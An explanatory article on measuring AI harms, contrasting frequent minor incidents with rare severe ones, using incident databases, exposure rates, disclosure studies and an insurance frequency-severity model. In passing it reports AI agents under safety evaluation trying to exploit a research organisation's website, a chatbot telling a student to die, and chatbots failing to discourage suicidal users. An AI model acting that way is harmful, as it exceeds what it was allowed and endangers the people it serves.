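# Weighing the severity of AI harms: why rare incidents can matter more than frequent ones

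## What incidents, severity and risk mean in AI evaluation

Organisations evaluate AI systems to decide whether to release them, buy them or keep using them. Much of their evidence is a count of the times a system has caused harm in use or the tests it has failed. Evaluators also try to rate each harm's severity, or how bad it is, and estimate how likely it is. The same systems can rank differently on these measures.

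Suppose a city's benefits office is choosing between two systems for checking claims. One makes about 300 mistakes a year, such as asking a claimant for a document she has already sent or setting a payment a day late, and a clerk corrects each one within a week. The other has worked in a neighbouring city for three years without a recorded error. In its fourth year, it wrongly labels several hundred families as fraudsters. That city stops their payments, and some lose their homes before anyone finds the fault.

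Which system a buyer should prefer depends on how likely the second failure was from the start, how many claims each system handled, how badly the families fared and how much of the damage was reversible. An incident count includes none of this information. Most buyers would rather have the 300 small mistakes if such a failure happens about once in ten years, but many would not if it happens once in ten thousand years.

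The second system has a real counterpart. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a risk prediction system that the Dutch Tax Authority used to detect welfare fraud. Journalists discovered in 2018 that it had wrongly accused thousands of families of defrauding the childcare benefit scheme. The authority cut off payments, and thousands of households fell into debt.

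### Incidents and near misses

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Published definitions mostly agree on what an incident is but disagree about how to classify near misses.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that develops common policy standards, settled its terms in 2024. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads" to harm. The harm must fall under one of four headings:

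- injury to people or damage to their health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

AI incidents include deliberate misuse and harm that occurs before any release of the system, such as when a developer infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary material.

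The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, and Perset and Aranda include near misses in this category. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, counts near misses as incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) does too, and reports that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025.

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) classifies an event as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, the event qualifies. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually does not qualify, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm. The first event therefore adds to the incident total under the database's rules but not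 under the OECD's, which class it as a hazard. Anyone comparing two suppliers' incident totals needs to know which convention each supplier followed.

Definitions also differ in how closely they tie the harm to the AI. The OECD accepts an indirect link. Atherton and McGregor apply a "but-for" test, checking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They add that a system can be a but-for cause without being solely to blame, since the developer, the operator or the user may be partly responsible. Hoffmann and Frase are stricter and require a clear chain of events from the AI's behaviour to the harm. Their definition would exclude a self-driving car's crash caused by a snapped brake line, even though an AI system was driving.

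### Harm and severity

Hoffmann and Frase divide harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is material, such as a broken arm, a damaged car or lost income, so a third party can observe it and verify it later. Intangible harm includes psychological harm, loss of trust and damage to a company's reputation. In their example, a child sees a violent video on YouTube. An onlooker may notice tears, but the child could be harmed without crying, and the harm is hard to verify later. Observers agree more readily about tangible harm, so data on it are more consistent. One kind can lead to the other, as when someone has to pay for treatment for psychological harm.

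Severity depends on how grave a harm is for those it affects, how many people or things it reaches, and how fully they can be restored to their earlier situation. Perset and Aranda define levels of severity. A *serious* incident involves a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. The level above is an AI disaster, which disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. They leave each jurisdiction to decide what "serious" means, and they allow that smaller incidents may accumulate into a serious one.

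The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident almost as the OECD does, but the two definitions differ on rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, any infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights qualifies, whereas the OECD requires a serious violation. A minor breach of privacy law could therefore be a serious incident under the EU definition and an ordinary one under the OECD's. Under the infrastructure clauses of both, a grave outage does not qualify if engineers can reverse it. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) object in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the EU definition leaves out many harms that are serious by common-sense standards.

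Under the Act, the severity of an incident already affects how quickly it must be reported. Article 73 gives suppliers of high-risk systems, which include software for ranking job applicants, at most 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as the permanent loss of a power station. The shorter limit for infrastructure suggests that the drafters considered how urgently a response is needed as well as how grave the harm is.

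The OECD has also drawn up a standard form for reporting incidents. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists the form's seven compulsory items, which include severity, and 22 optional ones, which include the number of people affected and how widely the system was in use.

### Exposure, likelihood and risk

Whether 300 mistakes is many or few depends on how much the system is used. Mengesha and colleagues define exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur. The natural measure is miles driven for a self-driving car and claims processed for the benefits office. Dividing incidents by exposure gives the incident rate. If the first system checked a million claims in the year, its rate was 3 mistakes per 10,000 claims; if it checked 10,000, the rate was 3 per 100. Mengesha and colleagues found that for most types of AI harm, data on deployment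 and use either do not exist or are not public, so analysts have to estimate exposure from surveys and other partial sources.

Likelihood is the probability that a harm will occur over some stated period or amount of use. An incident rate is a good estimate of likelihood when incidents are common, but it can be far off for a rare failure. The day before the second system accused the families, its incident rate was zero even though there was already some chance it would fail. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, adds that an organisation that cannot measure a system's risks properly should not conclude from this that they are high or low.

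The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. NIST defines it as a composite measure of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, and Perset and Aranda's wording is close to both. They give the example of a chemical plant, where an explosion is a greater risk if many people live nearby. The neighbours increase the severity of an explosion without changing its probability.

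None of these definitions includes a rule for combining the two quantities. One common method is to calculate the expected loss by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose each of the first system's 300 mistakes a year costs €40 of a clerk's time, or €12,000 in total, and the second system's failure would do €5 million of damage across everyone affected.

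| Second system fails, on average | Its expected loss per year | First system's loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| once in 100 years | €50,000 | €12,000 |
| once in 417 years | about €12,000 | €12,000 |
| once in 1,000 years | €5,000 | €12,000 |

With these invented figures, the buyer's preference switches at a failure rate of about once in 417 years. Three years without a failure are weak evidence of which side of that rate a system is on, because a system with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year would still get through three years without a failure 97 times out of 100. The calculation also assumes that the loss of a home can be measured in euros and that a buyer should care only about the average loss. People who accept the definition of risk can reject both assumptions.

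### Harm to people and loss to the organisation

The €5 million in that example combines what the families suffered with what the failure cost the city. Official definitions often combine them too. NIST's list of those who can suffer harm includes individuals, communities, organisations and the planet, and Perset and Aranda count an organisation's financial losses as harm to property. But the Dutch families' debts were harm to people, while any money the Tax Authority later paid out and any public trust it lost were losses to the organisation that had used the system.

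An AI failure can disrupt its operator's work while doing little harm to people, or the reverse. On 9 November 2026, an autonomous bus hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, on the first day of a trial service. According to a city notice reproduced in the AI Incident Database, no passengers or crew were injured. The city suspended the service, and nearly all the harm was to the operation itself. By contrast, when a hiring program wrongly discards an application, the applicant loses a job and never learns why, while the employer may never notice a loss.

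Reputational damage, meaning a lasting loss of trust and the losses that follow from it, can affect an organisation or an individual. A company may lose customers after its chatbot gives dangerous advice. A person's reputation may suffer because of a system he never used. Another entry in the database concerns a video, reportedly altered with AI, that showed a Slovenian surgeon endorsing a supposed remedy for parasites. Perset and Aranda group damage to an individual's reputation with violations of rights, and damage to an organisation's reputation with harm to property.

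The distinction is relevant to who decides how much risk is acceptable. NIST describes risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. It also observes that the risk remaining after all precautions directly affects users and communities, who may have had no part in the decision. A buyer that records only its own losses will value harm to other people at what it expects that harm to cost it in compensation, fines and lost business, which in the job applicant's case is close to zero.

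### Audits and procurement assessments

An audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against criteria set by a law, a technical standard or the organisation's own policy. The auditors may be the supplier's own staff, an outside firm, a research group or a regulator. They run tests, read documentation and review incident records. Their findings inform decisions about whether to release or certify a system, what to repair first and whether to withdraw a product already in use.

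The AI Act's conformity assessment is similar to an audit but more formal, and establishes whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Independent bodies that assess other organisations' systems may test, inspect and certify them. The result applies to the system as it was when assessed, so the Act uses the term "substantial modification" for a later change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

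Testing can itself cause incidents. In late October 2026, the firm Trajectory Labs was running safety evaluations of AI agents, systems that take actions on a computer by themselves. According to the AI Incident Database, the agents tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation.

A procurement assessment is a buyer's evaluation of a system before acquiring it. Staff from purchasing, legal, security and the department that will use the system usually share the work, sometimes with outside advisers. They decide whether to buy, from which supplier and on what conditions, such as a human check on every refusal or a requirement that the supplier report incidents. They may use an audit report as evidence, but it is seldom enough, because the auditor compared the system with a standard and the buyer has to compare it with the alternatives for one particular use.

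NIST describes several obstacles to that comparison. The supplier may measure risk differently from the buyer, or may not disclose how it measured risk. Laboratory results may not hold in daily operation. The buyer may also use the system in a way that creates dangers the developer never considered and the buyer doesn't recognise. If the system will take over work that people do now, the buyer also needs to know how often those people make mistakes and how bad the mistakes are. NIST calls this the human baseline and concedes that it is difficult to establish because AI systems carry out tasks differently from humans.

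### Public collections of incidents

Buyers and auditors who want evidence from beyond the supplier's own records can turn to public collections, of which two are the most prominent.

Anyone may submit a news article or other document to the AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative. Human editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. Atherton and McGregor stress that the entries record public allegations, and the editors do not rule on whether each claim is true. The numbering had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026. Each incident gets one number, regardless of how much harm it involves. Incident 1825 is the bus's collision with the wall in Toyooka, while incident 1824 is a Taiwanese romance scam whose organisers allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least US$28 million.

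The OECD collects its entries automatically. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and picks out events that involve AI, and language models then sort these into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. In mid-November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 entries, roughly ten times as many as the database. The total includes hazards, and the models apply that label broadly. One entry, for example, is a forecast that AI will eliminate some 800,000 German jobs over 15 years. The OECD expects press reports to capture only part of what happens.

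Neither collection was created to measure severity, but others have added severity ratings. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify 1,600 entries from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of harm and severity. Its makers have spot-checked the results but have not yet finished validating them systematically, so they advise readers to treat the patterns as indicative.

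## What incident counts measure and what they miss

The number of incidents on record depends on how often a system causes harm per unit of use, how much people use it, and what share of the harmful events reach the record. These factors multiply:

recorded incidents = harm per unit of use × amount of use × probability that an event is recorded

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that a rising incident count alone does not show whether AI systems have become more dangerous, more widely used or more heavily reported on.

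Suppose a benefits office triples the number of claims it handles with an AI system. Meanwhile the supplier halves the error rate, and a simpler complaints form leads more claimants to report mistakes.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims handled | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Errors per 10,000 claims | 40 | 20 |
| Errors that occur | 400 | 600 |
| Share of errors that claimants report | 50% | 60% |
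| Errors on record | 200 | 360 |

The recorded total rises by 80 per cent, although each claim is half as likely to go wrong. Recorded errors fall from 20 per 10,000 claims in the first year to 12 in the second, which understates the improvement because reporting also changed. Claimants as a group still suffer more errors, 600 instead of 400, so a falling error rate does not mean that total harm is falling.

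Crash reports for driverless vehicles in the United States show the same pattern. Federal rules require companies to report certain crashes that happen while an automated driving system is in use or shortly afterwards. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 such incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most involving property damage but not injury. They estimate that the vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Incidents nearly doubled, but incidents per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

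### Estimating exposure

Those mileage figures are estimates. A trade association publishes mileage totals for the industry, and Mengesha and colleagues interpolated between them to estimate the 2024 figure. The totals stopped in May 2025, so for the rest of that year they relied on Waymo, the largest operator, which announced its 100 millionth mile in July 2025 and its 200 millionth in February 2026. They scaled Waymo's mileage up to the whole industry using its market share, which was 49 per cent judged by miles and 68 per cent judged by crash reports, and took the average. Using only one of these shares would put the 2025 rate at roughly 4.4 or 7.5 incidents per million miles. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the choice of share does not change the conclusion.

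Their general method always starts by asking how many harmful events occur in a given period among certain people or systems exposed to harm in a certain way. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. The best evidence is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as the federal crash reports. Without one, the analyst combines partial sources, as with the mileage, or asks experts for a plausible range. If the experts cannot agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate. The analyst is only as confident in the result as in the weaker of the two estimates.

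Mengesha and colleagues tried this on a much harder case. They asked how often an American seeks support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. No public source counts such conversations, but OpenAI has said that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that share to the estimated number of American users of all chatbots, and got about 4 million conversations seeking such support in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then used OpenAI's published test results comparing its models' responses to infer that about 60 per cent of responses were inadequate until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent for the rest of the year.

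The estimated number of harmful conversations therefore rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while the proportion of relevant conversations that were harmful fell from 60 to about 33 per cent. Mengesha and colleagues call this combination "mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing while harm per use is shrinking. The label could mislead a reader who missed the increase of 1.6 million harmful conversations.

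The estimate also assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. ChatGPT's share of use fell from around 80 to around 60 per cent over the two years, and some of the growing remainder is companion chatbots, which are popular with teenagers and designed to agree with their users. To allow for such errors, the method gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means the true value probably lies between half and double the estimate. A computer draws many random values from these ranges and works out the trend each time. With factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, 59 per cent of the draws showed a mitigating trend, 10 per cent showed an escalating one, and the rest were too close to call. For driverless vehicles, where the crash count is much more certain, 91 per cent showed a mitigating trend. These percentages depend on the uncertainty factors, which the analysts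 chose by judgement.

Incident counts are more reliable for comparing two periods than for estimating the level of harm in either, because consistent underreporting doesn't affect the comparison. If the record misses nine incidents in ten in both years, the ratio between the two years is still correct. This works only while the share of incidents reported stays the same. In data that the telecoms company Verizon collects from many contributors, breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues attributed the fall to noise and a changing mix of contributors, and declined to say whether AI-enabled attacks on such firms were getting worse.

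### Which incidents reach the record

According to Mengesha and colleagues, a harmful event must pass six filters before it appears in a public database. Someone must notice the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, make a record that survives, and get that record to a person who reports it. The database's editors or software must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident.

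Differences at each filter compound. If one kind of harm has a 90 per cent chance of passing each filter, 53 per cent of cases reach the database. With a 50 per cent chance at each, fewer than 2 per cent do, so two equally common harms would differ more than thirtyfold in the count. The harms most likely to get through are sudden and dramatic, with an English-speaking victim who has the means to complain. At the other extreme, Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having described the pattern.

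In the chatbot case, they found two matching incidents for 2024 in the AI Incident Database, compared with their estimate of 2.4 million harmful conversations. Both were suicides. The press had picked out the most serious outcomes, so readers can infer little about the other conversations from the number of entries or their typical severity.

Counts can also be too high. The OECD's monitor groups news articles within a rolling window of four days, so a crash in March and a lawsuit about it in June may become two entries. But a single entry in either collection may cover thousands of victims.

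### Comparing a database with mandatory reports

Autonomous vehicles are a rare case where a press-based count can be checked against a fuller record. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report collisions within ten days and to state its total autonomous mileage each year. Abraham and colleagues compared the 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database from July 2014 to February 2025, month by month, with California's collision reports. They say the two records overlap for 85 months, but the dates they give for the overlap, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

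The database had between zero and four incidents a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was weak, at 0.123 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so either series accounts for about 1.5 per cent of the variation in the other. Shifting one series by up to six months never raised the correlation above 0.2, so late press coverage does not explain the mismatch.

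Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", according to how high the number of incidents was and whether it was rising. They did this separately for the database and the state reports. The results matched in 15.3 per cent of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7 per cent. Cohen's kappa expresses this as the share of the possible improvement over chance:

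κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. Someone using the database to judge which phase California was in would have done little better than guessing.

In October 2023, the driverless-taxi company Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the state record then fell to almost zero, but incidents in the database rose slightly because press coverage had surged.

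Part of the mismatch comes from a difference in scope. The database includes incidents outside California, as well as software faults and near misses that didn't lead to a collision. A database that reliably captured the worst crashes could be useful even if it correlated poorly with a list of all collisions, but the comparison does not test whether this one captures them reliably. Weighting the same 75 incidents by severity also gives a somewhat different trend from counting them.

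Abraham and colleagues then divided the database incidents by California mileage, which was available from December 2020 to November 2024. They counted 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million. The number of incidents per month was flat, while the rate per million miles fell by 0.023 a month. They attribute the number of incidents to increased driving rather than increased danger. But the decline in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), meaning that a trend at least this strong would appear about 27 per cent of the time if the true rate were constant. The calculation also divides incidents from several places by miles driven in California alone. It therefore doesn't establish that the vehicles became safer, though it gives no sign that they became more dangerous.

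Nobody records how much deepfake tools are used, so in a companion study of 296 deepfake incidents, Abraham and colleagues measured exposure by the stars, a kind of bookmark, that programmers had given to eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. Recorded incidents surged in 2023, but when they adjusted for the tools' popularity and for press attention, the shift came a year earlier, in March 2022. This broad pattern held under several changes to the assumptions. But stars show how many programmers took an interest in a tool, which may be a poor guide to how many fakes people made with it.

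### What companies tell investors

A buyer might hope to avoid relying on press reports by reading what suppliers say about themselves. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important, and they can be liable for misstatements.

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked whether known incidents appear in these filings. Of 1,389 entries in the AI Incident Database dated 2019 to 2026, they linked 307 to 21 listed American companies. For each incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months and recorded the most specific mention they found.

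| Most specific mention in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

A re-check moved one General Motors case from the second row to the first, bringing the first row's total to five. The general language matched both the technology and the type of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. To see whether their keyword searches had missed anything, Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents with no specific mention, and found nothing new.

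Most of the incidents that did appear had cost the company money or brought formal legal trouble. Zillow, the property company, reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported one of about $478 million at Cruise, which it owned. Seven cases are too few to show whether companies are more likely to disclose incidents that harm people more seriously. Companies disclosed two of 42 severe incidents and four of 215 limited ones, but even if the true rates differed threefold, the test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

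These results do not show that any company broke the law, since an incident can be serious for its victims but immaterial to investors. Companies may also have discussed incidents in press releases or earnings calls, which the study did not search. Four companies, Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft, account for 238 of the 307 incidents, but leaving out the five companies with the most incidents only lowers the share of incidents without a specific mention from 97.7 to 92.5 per cent.

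*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with a less demanding test, checked whether company filings had mentioned the type of risk behind each of 1,901 incidents, either at any time before the incident or in the next report. For half of the incidents, they had not. Filings covered the risk type for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes.

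In November 2024, Alphabet's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to the company's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent. Alphabet's filings had warned of the kind of harm the student suffered, but not of the harm to the news outlets. The share of incidents whose risk type never appears in filings depends partly on how finely one sorts risks. It is 50 per cent with 24 narrow categories and 42 per cent with seven broad ones.

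Companies themselves reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents. A buyer who ranked suppliers by the incidents in their filings would mainly compare how often AI failures had cost those suppliers money.

### Minor incidents as a warning of major ones

The best reason to count incidents anyway is that minor ones are common enough to measure. If events occur independently, chance variation in a count is roughly the square root of the count. A system with 400 minor errors a year will typically vary by about 20, or 5 per cent, so an evaluator can soon tell whether a repair has halved the error rate. With four severe failures a year, the typical variation is two, or 50 per cent, so a drop by half could easily be chance. If minor and severe failures have the same causes, the evaluator can watch the minor ones and act before a severe one happens. Abraham and colleagues have doubts about raw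 counts, but they also suggest that less severe incidents may precede serious ones, and that responding to fast-growing types of incident could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe.

Workplace safety managers have long relied on the same idea, which goes back to H. W. Heinrich, an American insurance engineer whose *Industrial Accident Prevention* was first published in 1931. Heinrich pictured accidents as a triangle, with one major injury at the top, 29 minor injuries below it and 300 accidents without injury at the base. On this view, reducing the number of accidents at the base also reduces the number of major injuries.

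The accident triangle combines a claim about ratios with a claim about causes, and the ratios can hold even if the accidents don't share causes. A firm that doubles its workforce will probably have about twice as many cut fingers and twice as many fatal falls, even if the two are unrelated. Safer knives would then reduce the cuts but not the falls. Raw counts of minor and major accidents both rise with exposure, so a match between them proves little about shared causes. A better test is whether deaths rise and fall with the *rate* of minor injuries.

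Whether minor incidents in an AI system warn of severe ones depends on whether they share a cause. A benefits system might ask claimants for documents it already has because it misreads scanned forms, and accuse people of fraud because of a faulty risk score. Fixing the form reading would sharply reduce the incident count but wouldn't prevent the false accusations. If the system instead sometimes confuses claimants who share a name, that fault could send one person a redundant request for documents and stop another's payments, so each such request would be a warning of the more serious error.

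### Injury rates and deaths in construction

Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, ran a test of this kind in the American construction industry. TRIR, the total recordable incident rate, is the standard measure of workplace safety in the United States. A work-related injury or illness is recordable if, for example, it needs more than first aid or keeps the worker off the job. The rate is

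TRIR = recordable incidents × 200,000 / hours worked

and 200,000 hours is about a year's work for 100 full-time employees. The measure corrects for exposure but ignores severity. A cut that needs four stitches adds as much to it as a death does, and a near miss that could have killed someone adds nothing.

Much of the study concerns how imprecise the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) is. A firm with one recordable injury in 200,000 hours has a TRIR of 1.0, but the 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with that record, runs from 0.18 to 5.66. In another example, a firm with seven injuries in 980,000 hours reports a TRIR of 1.4, and a larger firm with 24 injuries in 6 million hours reports 0.8. Their intervals, 0.69 to 2.95 and 0.54 to 1.19, overlap so much that the difference may be chance, even though the larger firm looks almost twice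 as safe. To report a rate of 1.0 accurately to one decimal place, a firm would need about 300 million hours of work.

Ten construction companies supplied monthly figures for recordable injuries, deaths and hours worked over 15 years. (The original version of the study, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), gives 17 years.) The researchers fitted several statistical models to each company's past rates, kept the best one and tested how well it predicted other rates from the same company. The predictions succeeded in only 2 to 4 per cent of trials, so the researchers conclude that TRIR is 96 to 98 per cent random. Past rates predicted future ones reasonably well only with at least 100 months of data. The researchers found no association between changes in TRIR and deaths, and infer that deaths occur for different reasons from most recordable injuries. In their view, this debunks the idea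 that lowering TRIR lowers the risk of the worst accidents.

That last step goes further than the evidence. The article does not report how many deaths there were or how large an association the data could have ruled out, and it cites a doctoral thesis for the details of the analysis. More importantly, a very noisy measure correlates only weakly even with things closely related to it. If only 3 per cent of the variation in an injury rate were real, even a perfect link between a firm's true injury risk and its true risk of deaths would produce a correlation of at most 0.17, and chance variation in the deaths would reduce it further. We would expect to find no association if minor and fatal accidents had separate causes, but we would expect nearly the same result if they shared causes and the monthly figures were too noisy to show it.

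The reported amount of data is also hard to believe. The article gives 3.26 trillion hours over 15 years, which is the full-time work of about 109 million people, far more than ten construction firms could employ. Each firm would have logged about 1.8 billion hours a month, six times what the authors say is enough for a rate accurate to one decimal place, so chance would hardly have affected its figures. A total of 3.26 billion hours would imply a believable workforce of about 109,000 and fit the finding of randomness much better.

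The argument about precision follows from the arithmetic of rare events, so it doesn't depend on the companies' data. That argument alone shows that a firm's injury rate over a few months or years is a poor guide to whether the firm is likely to have a fatal accident. The evidence doesn't settle whether minor and fatal accidents in construction share causes.

Safety professionals who thought the industry had become obsessed with TRIR welcomed the study, according to the trade magazine ENR. Most later work has been on finding a replacement. CSRA's *Alternatives to TRIR*, a page from the research alliance behind the study, lists articles from 2023 and 2024 that propose checking whether safeguards against high-energy hazards are in place and measuring injuries by severity. The consultancy Exponent (2023) describes a follow-up article that recommends combining several measures because each has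 weaknesses, and notes that TRIR was still the industry's main standard.

Others have questioned the quality of the records. BCSP's *Does OSHA's Injury Tracking Application Data Provide Reliable Representation* cites a 2017 evaluation suggesting that up to 66 per cent of American injury reporting could be in error. Under-reporting is a particular problem for the triangle because a firm can leave a sprained wrist out of its records much more easily than a death. The Safety Mag's *Three key problems with that one safety metric* says companies can keep injury rates in their internal reports but should not base any consequential decision on them. These sources are proposals and commentary, and none repeats the analysis of deaths.

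### Where counts remain useful

Some AI systems avoid the problem of imprecise counts because they make far more decisions in a year than a construction firm has accidents. Suppose the benefits office handles a million claims a year and finds 300 wrongly delayed payments. If only chance were at work, the next year's figure would usually fall between about 250 and 350. If it is 400 for the same number of claims, something has probably changed, and the office has good reason to look for the fault.

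That inference is safe only if the office still defines a delayed payment the same way, knows how many claims it handled and finds errors in the same way. A new complaints form would change how it finds errors. The office could avoid this problem by having clerks check a random sample of decisions every month, because it would then choose the share of decisions checked instead of relying on an unknown share of claimants to report errors. The sample has to be large if the errors are uncommon.

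Comparing two suppliers is harder, because they have to use the same definition of an incident and the same measure of exposure, and look for errors about equally thoroughly. A supplier that looks harder for its own failures will report more of them. If these conditions hold, the buyer should compare the confidence intervals as well as the rates, or it may pay extra for a difference that is due to luck.

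Public databases rarely meet these conditions, but they have other uses. Mengesha and colleagues treat the number of matching incidents as a minimum for the harm that has occurred. That minimum can be informative when it is already high, but a minimum of zero doesn't show that no harm has occurred. For this reason, Abraham and colleagues name the lowest of their six phases "no evidenced occurrence" and describe it as an absence of evidence.

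The entries can also contain information that the counts miss. Abraham and colleagues read the reports on autonomous vehicles and used their knowledge of the industry to identify Waymo's early testing in California in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. They found these turning points without the state's collision data, even though their statistical model had failed to recover the pattern from the monthly counts. One well-documented entry may be enough to show an auditor that a failure is possible and to justify testing for it.

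Minor incidents can be a warning of severe failures when investigators have traced both to the same fault. For the claimants who share a name, the office could count mistaken matches per 100,000 claims, including those a clerk caught in time, and expect fewer wrongly stopped payments if that rate fell. The rate would not help the office judge the risk score.

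## When a rare loss outweighs many small ones

When a system's minor and severe failures have different causes, the rate of one is a poor guide to the rate of the other. A buyer has to estimate separately how often each kind happens and how large the resulting loss is, then combine the estimates. Insurers have a standard method for this called the frequency-severity model.

### The frequency-severity model

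Frequency is the number of losses in a period. Severity, in this model, is simply the amount of money each loss costs. In Actuarial Community's *Aggregate Loss Models* (2021), a short course on insurance mathematics, the total loss is

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

N is the number of losses in the period, which is usually six months or a year. X₁ is the cost of the first loss, X₂ is the cost of the second, and so on. S is the total cost. Nobody knows N or any of the costs in advance, so all of them are random quantities.

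The expected loss is the average number of losses multiplied by their average cost:

E(S) = E(N) × E(X)

Here E is the average over all the ways the period could turn out. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same calculation when pricing insurance against AI failures. It multiplies the cost of an incident by the expected number of incidents, which is the probability of an incident per use times the amount of use.

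Two systems can have the same expected loss even though one's total loss varies much more from year to year. The usual measure of this variation is the variance, the average squared distance from the expected loss. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to interpret because it is in dollars.

If incidents occur independently at a constant average rate λ (lambda), their number follows a Poisson distribution. The variance is then the incident rate multiplied by the mean squared loss, a result derived in Loss Data Analytics' *Aggregate Loss Guided Tutorials*:

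Var(S) = λ × E(X²)

Because variance depends on squared losses, a loss ten times as large adds ten times as much to the expected loss but a hundred times as much to the variance.

Both formulas assume that the cost of an incident doesn't depend on the cost of the others or on how many there are. A faulty software update could break this assumption by making errors more common and more serious in the same month, which would make bad years worse than the model predicts.

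### Two suppliers

Suppose a buyer is choosing between two systems. Supplier A's system has 200 incidents a year, each costing $2,000. Supplier B's system has four such incidents a year, but it also has a severe failure once every 50 years on average, costing $40 million. These figures are invented, and the costs include losses to everyone affected as well as to the buyer.

| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
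|---|---|---|
| Expected annual loss | 200 × $2,000 = $400,000 | 4 × $2,000 + 0.02 × $40 million = $808,000 |
| Variance | 200 × 2,000² = 8 × 10⁸ | 4 × 2,000² + 0.02 × 40,000,000² ≈ 3.2 × 10¹³ |
| Standard deviation | about $28,000 | about $5.7 million |

A has about 50 times as many incidents as B but half the expected loss. B's minor incidents make up 1 per cent of its expected loss and almost none of its variance.

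A buyer who looked at B's record would probably not discover this, because the chance of no severe event in five years is e^(−0.02 × 5), or about 90 per cent. In that case, one customer's records would show only around 20 minor incidents.

Which supplier is better on expected loss depends on how often B's severe event happens. Let r be its rate per year. The two suppliers are equal when

$8,000 + r × $40 million = $400,000

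which gives r = 392,000 / 40,000,000 = 0.0098. The break-even rate is therefore 0.98 per cent a year, or about once in 102 years. At the rate of 2 per cent in the example, A is the better choice.

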